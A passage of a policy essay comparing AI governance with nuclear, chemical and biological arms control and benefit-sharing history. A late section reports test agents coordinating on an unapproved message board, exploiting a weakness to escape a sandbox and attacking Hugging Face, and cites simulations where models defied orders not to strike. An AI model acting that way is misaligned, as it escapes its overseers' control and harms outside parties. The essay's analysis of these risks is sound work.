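But they also call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. The American army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, so the bomb was becoming a substitute for troops. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given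 up his bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

The two governments feared different things. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and most American policymakers were confident they would win a race. In terms of the bargaining model, both sides cared a great deal about relative gains and saw only a small shared hazard. Public fear could get a radical plan proposed, but it couldn't make the two governments fear the same thing.

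Public pressure changed what Moscow was willing to say. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. Within a month, Stalin had approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. But neither Stalin nor his foreign minister necessarily thought an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes their cables.

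### How Congress cut off Britain

The sharpest break in sharing was between two allies, Britain and the United States. British scientists had made the first detailed case for a bomb, and in 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' efforts. But the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, banned any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the death penalty could apply to passing on "restricted data", a category that included civilian information.

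The bill originally allowed more sharing. While Congress was debating it in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, later went to prison. Legislators renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". This is one of the few cases where we can see security fears change the text of a law on sharing.

Congress rejected an army-backed bill and gave authority to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but it still closed off foreigners' access. A civilian department also issued the order against Anthropic eighty years later, and civilian control did not protect foreigners' access then either.

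The Act was only part of the cause. In April 1946, before it passed, Britain proposed a way to continue cooperating, but the American and Canadian members of the joint committee objected on legal grounds, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had resisted sharing with the British even during the war.

Britain responded by secretly starting its own bomb programme in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". The Act delayed this ally's programme but did not stop it, and Britain tested a bomb in October 1952.

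Full cooperation took twelve years to return. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 made American defence officials feel vulnerable, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that their countries pool their efforts. Congress amended the law in July 1958, and the next day the two governments signed an agreement covering detailed information about weapons. Fear of the Soviet Union had helped end the sharing in 1946, when Washington worried that Britain would leak secrets, but it helped restore the sharing in 1958 because Washington wanted a stronger ally.

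### Atoms for Peace

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the monopoly that American secrecy was supposed to protect. Truman's government still promoted the Baruch Plan until 1952, when he asked a panel under Oppenheimer for new ideas. Washington did not accept the consequences of the Soviet test until January 1953, when, according to the lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the panel found that the nuclear threat had changed since 1946.

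Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He asked governments to contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, farming and medicine. He said he wanted to hasten "the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear", according to the text published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The United States, which had the most nuclear bombs, was deliberately trying to change how people thought about the technology.

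Access opened quickly after the speech. Less than nine months later, in August 1954, Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act that made it easier for American companies to build reactors and for the government to cooperate with other countries. The law had causes besides his language. According to *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, Republicans in Congress had been drafting amendments since 1950 because they wanted private ownership of nuclear plants. By 1954 the scientific and industrial communities also wanted the law changed, and the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to protect through secrecy.

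The international part took longer. Governments met in October 1956 to settle the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, eleven years after the Baruch Plan. The agency inspects civilian nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology, but it owns no uranium mines and cannot abolish any country's bombs. *The Nuclear Power Bargain*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the proposed bank of nuclear material never came about. The superpowers mostly supplied friendly countries. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the United States sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under related programmes and the Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons.

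Meanwhile, nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Nuclear Engineering International accuses Atoms for Peace of giving this build-up political cover. Whether or not Eisenhower intended that, peaceful language came with more sharing but no limit on weapons. Critics of weapon framing often assume that softer language would help with both sharing and limits.

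### The bargain of 1968

Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and it took effect in 1970. Ireland had proposed such a treaty in 1958, but the superpowers took it up seriously only after more countries had built bombs or looked able to. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China tested one the following year.

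The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, but they promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members agree not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, with particular attention to developing countries.

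Seeing nuclear technology as a weapon created a reason to share it. Countries such as West Germany, Italy and Japan had advanced industries and did not want renouncing the bomb to leave them behind. The nuclear powers had to offer them something in return for their signatures. A government that can build a dangerous technology by itself has bargaining power that a poor country without that ability lacks.

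On safety, nuclear weapons have spread less than Kennedy feared. Only ten countries have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nobody can say how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty, because American security guarantees and the cost of a programme also held some back.

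### India's test and the suppliers' club

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the reactor used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had supplied India on the understanding that it would use the technology for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty, but it showed that a country could turn shared technology into a bomb.

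The leading nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, the group agreed to attach conditions to nuclear exports and to be especially reluctant to sell plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Cold War rivals could evidently cooperate on safety by limiting what other countries could buy.

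Developing countries complained that a few exporters had narrowed the Article IV promise without consulting the countries it was made to. An IAEA committee discussed guarantees of supply from 1980 to 1987 and ended without agreement. In 1992 the exporters went further and required most customers to open all their nuclear activities to inspection. In 2008, at the United States' urging, they exempted India from this rule, although India still had not signed the treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998. Countries that had given up the bomb could reasonably ask what they had gained by it, since India could now buy from the same exporters.

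The most bitter dispute is over Iran, which cites Article IV to defend its right to enrich uranium. Its opponents reply that the right covers only peaceful programmes and that Iran hid parts of its programme. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Governments have best kept the promise to share nuclear technology when the technology is of little use for making bombs. The IAEA helps countries treat cancer with radiation and control pests with insects sterilized by radiation. In the 1990s, it used sterile insects to help Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly from its main island. But the agency pays for inspections from its members' compulsory dues and relies largely on voluntary contributions for this kind of help, a difference that developing countries have long resented.

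In Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers also promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The promise produced no benefits because the explosions turned out to be impractical. Governments later negotiated a treaty to ban all nuclear tests.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

If civilian nuclear assistance leads to weapons, the suppliers were reacting to a real danger, and describing the technology as a weapon only drew attention to it. *Atoms for peace* (2003), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concludes that Eisenhower's programme sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Persuasion's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* also says that countries made bombs with supposedly peaceful plants, and calls India a major beneficiary of the programme. But it puts Britain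 and Russia on the same list, and both had tested bombs before Eisenhower proposed the programme.

Matthew Fuhrmann tested the idea statistically in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using civilian nuclear agreements from the second half of the twentieth century. He found that countries that received more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they later faced a military threat. He argues that civilian projects train engineers and supply equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper to build and the programme more likely to succeed. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) looked at the IAEA's own assistance and found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes for making and handling reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

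The main difficulty is that a government that wants the option of a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. The help could then be a sign of its ambitions rather than their cause, and statistical controls only partly address this. Few countries have tried to build a bomb, so a handful of cases can change the results.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Matthew Kroenig argued in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb design or making weapons-grade material, is what matters for the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb. He thinks a power programme makes secret work easier to detect and gives a country more to lose if foreign suppliers cut it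 off.

These findings are compatible. Most countries that received civilian nuclear help never built a bomb, but some kinds of help do bring a country closer to one. The evidence therefore supports strict controls on enrichment and plutonium extraction much more strongly than it supports treating every reactor or training course as a weapon. Separating the riskier kinds of help from the rest is harder with a general-purpose AI model.

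### Germs and chemicals

The sharing clauses in the biological and chemical treaties use almost the same words as Article IV.

| Treaty | Weapons banned | Inspections | Promise to share | Export controls that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear, except for five countries | Yes, by the IAEA | Article IV | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological, for all members | None | Article X | Australia Group |
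| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical, for all members | Yes, by its own organisation | Article XI | Australia Group |

The Australia Group is an informal group of exporting countries, set up in 1985 after Iraq used imported chemicals to make poison gas. It first restricted exports of chemicals and later added germs and laboratory equipment. Its members argue that they are carrying out another duty in both conventions, the duty not to help anyone make the banned weapons. Iran, Cuba and many other developing countries argue that the group breaks the sharing promises by restricting trade with countries that have joined the conventions and obeyed them.

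The chemical convention strengthens their complaint. In Article XI, members promise to review their existing rules and not to keep any restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that conflict with the treaty. In August 1992, the Australia Group's members said they would review their measures with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied. The group still exists and now has more than forty members.

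The two conventions had very different results on safety. Under the chemical convention, inspectors verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, finishing in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

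Members tried to fix that by negotiating a protocol on inspections from 1995 to 2001. The draft also included measures to put Article X into practice. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets, so neither the inspections nor the sharing measures were adopted. In December 2022, 50 years after the convention was signed, members were still asking a working group to design a mechanism for Article X.

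The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better way to make access depend on restraint. Its members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside it, which gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join and was part of why chemical companies supported the treaty. This arrangement rewards membership and compliance, whereas the Australia Group's export-control lists can still restrict sales to a country that has done everything the treaty requires.

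Governments made their safety commitments specific enough to check, except in biology. In all three treaties, they left the sharing clauses without amounts, deadlines or anyone to enforce them, and exporters then decided for themselves what the clauses allowed. Treating the technology as a weapon did not prevent governments from promising to share, but it gave exporters a ready justification for deciding how much.

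### Technologies that are not obviously weapons

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Dumbacher (2025) finds that technologies that look more like weapons have stronger international rules. This suggests that weapon framing is not the main obstacle to cooperation. She separates "kinetic" technologies, which have direct physical effects in war, from "non-kinetic" ones, which work through information. Binding treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Only voluntary norms and confidence-building measures cover cyberattacks, and no international agreement limits automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. Dumbacher thinks the harm from information technology is too intangible and its uses too varied for leaders to feel much urgency, and she expects the same with advanced AI.

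Her comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about framing. She sorted technologies by how they work, not by whether people described them as weapons. She chose nine examples, and two of them fit her pattern badly. Her kinetic list includes autonomous military systems, which have only a political declaration, and her non-kinetic list includes international rules on the use of radio frequencies, which are a binding treaty. Governments have cooperated on radio for more than a century without thinking of it as a weapon, because transmitters that ignore the rules interfere with one another.

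Dumbacher also notes that people compared earlier information technologies to nuclear weapons, even though scholars judged the comparison misleading. If so, the comparison did not lead to a binding treaty on cyberattacks, which is evidence against the view that calling AI a weapon will be enough to secure one. Governments did agree on some voluntary norms, which is weaker evidence against critics of the weapon framing.

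### HIV/AIDS

Security language has sometimes accompanied more sharing. In January 2000, the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, its first session on a health issue. That year, the Clinton administration declared the disease a national security threat. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush announced a five-year, $15 billion programme, mostly for treatment, prevention and care in Africa and the Caribbean.

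Stefan Elbe weighed the effects of calling HIV/AIDS a security threat in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006). He accepted that this language could raise awareness and money, but warned that it could move the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' rights. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because they matter most for security. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat could also make it harder to reduce the stigma around people who had it. Elbe wanted activists to use security language in ways that reduced these dangers, and did not conclude that they should stop using it.

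It is uncertain how much of the aid was due to the language. The price of a year's treatment fell from more than $10,000 to about $350 around the same time, after an Indian company offered generic drugs. Activists campaigned for access, and many of the American Christians who supported Bush's programme saw it as a moral duty. Bush called it "a work of mercy" when he announced it.

The comparison with AI is limited because nobody can turn an AIDS drug into a weapon. Sharing it reduced one threat without creating another, so officials who feared the disease had good reason to give the drugs away. Fear of nuclear weapons made officials hold back nuclear technology, because the technology that recipients wanted could also be used to build weapons. An AI model that finds software flaws raises the same problem.

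### Does fear produce governance?

Kritski and Almeida credit the fear of extreme risks with building support for arms control, environmental regulation and public health institutions. Their examples are real, but they are mostly successes. If fear also preceded many failures, a list of treaties will make it look more effective than it is. Judging its effect requires including the times when people were frightened and governments agreed on nothing.

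Governments have often failed to agree on controls for weapons that people feared. Between the world wars, many Europeans expected bombers to destroy their cities, and reformers proposed putting aviation under international control. Governments discussed abolishing bombers at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 but failed to agree. The 1944 Chicago Convention regulates civil flights and does not limit bombing. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed while memories of Hiroshima were fresh. Both superpowers then built hydrogen bombs, and no treaty restricted their nuclear tests until 1963. Kritski and Almeida acknowledge that there is still no global control on autonomous weapons, despite repeated UN warnings.

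Governments also reached some agreements when fear was low or falling. Gas terrified people after the First World War, but in 1925 governments banned only its use, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. They did not agree to destroy their stocks until 1993, after the Cold War had ended. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought they added little to the nuclear arsenal. Washington therefore lost little by joining the 1972 convention. Both this low opinion of the weapons and fear of disease contributed to the treaty.

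The best evidence for the fear argument is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958 without success, so the crisis probably helped. Both leaders feared a war that neither could control, which is closer to shared-hazard framing than to rival-weapon framing. But the treaty let them keep testing underground and did not limit the number of weapons.

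It is also unsafe to build the opposite case on failures. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They advise looking at how decisions were made along the way. On that evidence, fear helped get proposals considered, and agreement then depended on whether rivals could check on each other and how much they valued what they were giving up.

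The protection of the ozone layer is a rare case where fear quickly led to both safety rules and sharing. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to limit the chemicals that caused it. China and India, which wanted cheap refrigeration, stayed out at first. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay for substitutes and help transfer the technology, and both countries soon joined. As with the NPT, countries whose cooperation was necessary could demand help in return. But India gained no military advantage when a refrigerator factory switched to safer chemicals, so no one had a reason to withdraw the help.

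## Whether the weapon description is accurate

As with nuclear exports, how governments should handle AI depends on where the danger lies. If the most capable models are weapons, or close to it, diplomats who avoid the word will leave out the danger they most need to discuss. If they aren't, calling them weapons will steer governments towards remedies designed for bombs, such as secrecy and a short list of approved owners.

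Critics of the nuclear comparison worry mostly about those remedies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the comparison a flawed basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that people who equate AI with a nuclear attack may fall back into the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

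### AI and the bomb, feature by feature

The table compares a nuclear weapon with one of the most capable general-purpose models. It leaves out AI that armies build into weapons.

| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Advanced general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To destroy, or to threaten destruction | Whatever the user asks for, from translation to breaking into a network |
| Civilian value | None in practice | Large, in almost every industry |
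| Builder | Governments | Mostly private companies competing for customers |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone who has the weights can copy them; running the model takes chips |
| What inspectors can count | Warheads, missiles, nuclear material | Chips and data centres, but not what a model can do |
| Acting on its own | Does nothing until somebody sets it off | Can take steps that nobody asked for |

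In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis bluntly rejects the weapon description: AI "is not a weapon; it is a software tool and not easily made lethal". He adds that dozens of companies compete to make it for profit, and that having the best AI doesn't guarantee a country any strategic advantage. Lewis would measure success by company revenue and national income. He wants Washington to speed up research and connect more easily with innovators abroad, because he thinks hindering opponents can weaken America's own ability to invest.

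Lewis's remedy of more open research might spread the benefits of AI, but he proposes no joint limits on dangerous models. A government could therefore drop the weapon description without moving closer to safety cooperation. He also relies heavily on what the developers intend, but their intentions do not determine what a dual-use tool can do. Those intentions are also less clear than he suggests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists several partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies to develop military applications.

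For benefit-sharing, the most important difference between a general-purpose AI model and a nuclear warhead is that only the model has civilian uses. A government that withholds such a model from other countries also denies them help with diagnosis, teaching and programming. Nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and cancer treatment, is a much fairer comparison than the bomb. Some prominent figures have made only this broader comparison. According to AI Frontiers, Bill Gates said in 2019 that AI and nuclear technology were both promising and dangerous, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a guiding example.

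AI is harder to control than a bomb because it can be copied. A spy who steals a model's weights has the model itself, while one who steals a warhead design still needs uranium or plutonium. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds that know-how also spreads easily through open communities of developers. He thinks governance would have to move at "software speed", and that treaties like those used in arms control may be too slow. In this respect, the word "weapon" is misleading because it makes AI sound easier to control than it is. A Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in Digi24's Romanian news report *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, similarly argues that the nuclear comparison overstates how well nuclear controls have worked.

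For safety cooperation, the comparison between AI and weapons is weakest on inspection. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, and both governments could accept the result because it was a physical measurement that any trained expert could check. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a model's abilities or intentions. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the current methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

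Inspectors could count chips instead. Lewis doubts that anyone can deny AI to a rival this way, since the rival can combine weaker chips or write more efficient software. Mauricio Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, was more hopeful. He thought governments could reduce the problem to a difficulty they had already handled with nuclear weapons, if they focused on hardware and prepared the technical methods early. Even then, inspectors would learn nothing about a model already copied elsewhere by counting chips.

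### What scholars use the comparison for

Many researchers accept these differences and still find the nuclear comparison useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including Baker's, that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history or policy. These researchers typically justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies and their dual uses. They tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon system.

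Hatz's main finding is that much of this work doesn't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. Some authors borrow concepts, as Stafford and colleagues did when they combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Other authors use nuclear history as a warning. Boudreaux concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Still others use nuclear history to make radical ideas respectable. International control of AI chips sounds less absurd given that American officials proposed international ownership of uranium mines in 1946.

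Comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful because it shows how they differ. Scholars who examined the idea of an "IAEA for AI" mostly found that inspectors would struggle with software that changes quickly and leaves no radioactive trace. It helps to learn this before anyone builds such an agency.

The review also weakens the claim that thinking about AI in nuclear terms crowds out benefit-sharing. One of the 43 works it covers, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes that participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states outside the arrangement. Another adapts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps a mechanism for sharing benefits. Several others draw on the nuclear power industry, not nuclear weapons, for rules on insurance, accident reporting and outside audits.

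But Hatz selected only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and people who think the comparison worthless have little reason to write that kind of study. Her finding is also about scholars, who have a whole article to explain what they are and are not comparing. A minister may have only one sentence, which leaves the audience to guess which similarities the minister means.

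### Command, custody and the Manhattan Project

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison helpful for showing how power is concentrated in a few people, a point its users seldom mention. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models, although he runs an AI company himself.

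The similarity doesn't extend to the checks on that power. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch. AI executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons therefore wants regulation that binds every developer, and she doesn't think goodwill is enough. Her use of weapon language is unusual because she wants more people to have a say, whereas security officials usually use it to keep decisions among themselves.

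Gibbons also compares how nuclear weapons and AI models are controlled. The US military uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, while an AI company's business depends on distributing its product to as many people as possible. In her War on the Rocks article, Gibbons accepts that companies have taken modest precautions, such as the limited first release of Mythos 5 and a delay to OpenAI's most advanced model. She argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, developers should guard them as carefully as nuclear weapons, but she doubts this is possible now that models have spread so far.

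An official who calls an AI model equivalent to a nuclear weapon, and believes it, should not be content with a usage policy and a filter, or with selling the model to approved customers. Few governments act as if they believe this. Most behave in a way that fits the milder view that some uses of some models are dangerous.

Comparing an AI project to the Manhattan Project implies that a rival is racing to build the same thing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany could be building them. Gibbons recalls that Einstein later considered signing it his biggest regret. American scientists started work because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to one, and the race was largely imaginary. An American project to beat China to superintelligence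 could repeat the mistake if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not trying to build it first.

Some people who take the nuclear comparison seriously reject the project for this or a similar reason. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* (2025) reports that Eric Schmidt and his co-authors argue countries should be as wary of seeking a monopoly on superintelligence as they are of seeking one on nuclear weapons. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* uses the name for a project with a different purpose. The project would bring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and avoid an arms race with one another. It would also build highly secure government data centres. A listener evidently cannot tell from the words "Manhattan Project"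 alone whether the speaker wants more racing or less.

### The evidence that some models are weapon-like

Lewis's claim that AI is "not easily made lethal" looks weaker after the summer of 2026, at least for attacks on software. Mythos 5 worried the US government in June, and in July agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company.

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to Gibbons, OpenAI had put the agents in a "sandbox", a sealed environment with no internet connection, and given them a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents used an OpenAI repository to set up an unapproved message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. They eventually concluded that they had to leave the sandbox, so they exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts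 AI models, to get the information they needed.

If human hackers had done this on a government's orders, people would readily call their software a cyberweapon. The incident was not isolated, since Digi24 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The same skills would be very dangerous if used by someone who wanted to shut down a hospital or a power grid.

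The evidence for the comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker. According to the same report, these incidents had not caused large-scale damage, and their longer-term significance was still unclear. A city's residents can do nothing to stop a nuclear weapon from destroying it, but defenders can sometimes prevent a cyberattack by first repairing the flaws it depends on, perhaps with the help of the same model. This is why Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that wanted to protect their networks.

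Biological weapons come closer to the bomb in the number of people they could kill, and experts whom Gibbons cites argue that malicious users could develop them with AI's help. The weapon in this case is the pathogen. A model can supply knowledge and correct mistakes, but someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Governments can intervene at those stages too, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a government that treated the model as the whole weapon would neglect some of its best defences. It would still have good reason to stop the model from giving such help, because a model that can advise one skilled group can advise thousands of others just as easily.

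### A weapon that nobody aims

A weapon normally has a user who chooses the target, so preventing harm means keeping the weapon away from people who would choose badly. But many of the people most worried about advanced AI think the greatest danger is a system that no state or company controls. Miotti, whose campaign opposes superintelligence, sees this as the main way the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Makrehchi also lists autonomous agents that act against human wishes separately from people who use AI as a tool for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

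Restricting who can have AI, as one would with a weapon, would not have prevented the incident at Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI, an American company that was testing them for its own purposes, so no rule about nationality or approved customers would have stopped them. OpenAI needed a better sandbox and agents less willing to break out of it. Gibbons similarly says that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for AI.

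The word "weapon" also affects what a government wants. An official who hears that AI is a weapon will want it, ideally before anyone else. Hearing that the system may not obey its owner gives the official a reason to hold back and to want the rival to hold back too. In the bargaining model, the danger of losing control is the shared loss that makes restraint attractive. Describing that danger as a weapon could therefore hide the best argument for safety cooperation.

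Defenders of the word can reasonably reply that not all weapons obey their users. A contagious germ can infect the army that releases it, and governments banned biological weapons without assuming that anyone could aim them perfectly. Nuclear strategy also has metaphors for loss of control. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither would deliberately strike one, but each provocation makes an accident more likely. Kluth thinks this describes the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because nothing about AI is stable enough for the calm calculation that the dilemma assumes.

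Both comparisons help, but neither describes something that can work out what is stopping it and organise a way past it, as the Hugging Face agents did. Schelling was describing leaders who lose control of a crisis, and the petrol in his room does nothing until someone strikes a match. A germ spreads, but it cannot study how it is contained.

People disagree about how much weight to give this danger. The agents were pursuing a task that OpenAI had set, and nothing in Gibbons's account suggests that they had lasting aims of their own. Simulations give some further grounds for concern. Fujimoto and Benz cite one study in which five models, playing national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and another in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to. But models may behave differently with real weapons than in a text exercise,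 and those in both studies were older than the models of 2026. The claim that "weapon" hides the greatest danger also rests partly on a forecast, because the superintelligence that Miotti fears does not exist yet. An actual case now supports the smaller claim that a model can cause harm no user intended.

### Which models the word fits

"Weapon" is the wrong description of AI in general. Most people use the technology for ordinary work, and a system that translates text or reads X-rays is not a weapon. In a study of the atomic bomb's development, Ord (2022) wrote that such new technologies "are not weapons" and hoped that the world might therefore avoid the same arms-race dynamic.

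The word "cyberweapon" suits a model that can break into well-defended networks with little human help, when the person running it faces no effective safeguards. It therefore describes Mythos 5 much better than Fable 5, whose filters block the most dangerous requests. It would suit an equally capable model with public weights even better. In each case, though, the word leaves out the model's value to defenders. A government that withheld such a model from an ally would leave security flaws in the ally's systems that the ally could have used the model to find before someone else did.

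Calling AI a "nuclear" weapon is a stronger claim, and what AI systems have done so far does not justify it. The comparison could become a fair measure of the possible harm if developers build systems far more capable than people. But owners would be least sure of controlling those systems, so "weapon" would describe them less accurately than it describes Mythos.

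## What the United States, China and others agreed while using this language

In the two years from November 2024, governments announced a series of understandings about AI, while American officials compared it first to the Manhattan Project and then to nuclear weapons. If such language closes off cooperation, the understandings should have become rarer or weaker as the language spread. Those between the United States and China became more frequent, though they remained weak. None of the understandings in the table below is legally binding.

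| When and where | Language beforehand | What governments agreed | Benefits shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | A shared hazard: machines starting a nuclear war | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| February 2025, Paris | Opportunity; American warnings about regulation and authoritarian rivals | A statement on inclusive AI, without the United States and Britain | A $400 million fund for public-interest AI |
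| July 2025, Shanghai | "Winning the Race" in Washington, AI for everyone in Beijing | Nothing yet; China proposed a plan and an organisation | Chinese offers of help to poorer countries |
| August 2025, United Nations | AI as a civilian and development issue | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | A topic for discussion |
| February 2026, New Delhi | AI's "impact" and wide access to it | A voluntary declaration, with the United States and China | Promises without amounts |
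| May 2026, Beijing | American accusations of AI theft; alarm about Mythos | To hold a US-China dialogue | None |
| September 2026, Washington | "Digital nuclear weapons", the race, runaway agents | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | An exchange of views |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Shared risks", and "no illusions" about China | Humans stay involved in military decisions, by the American account | None; Washington had just tightened chip controls |

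This is a rough test, since officials often mixed several kinds of language and much else changed in the same months.

### Summits and the United Nations

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They were concerned that a machine could start a war neither country wanted, which is shared-hazard framing applied to an actual weapon. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its call for a Manhattan Project for AI three days later, so that comparison could not have affected the agreement.

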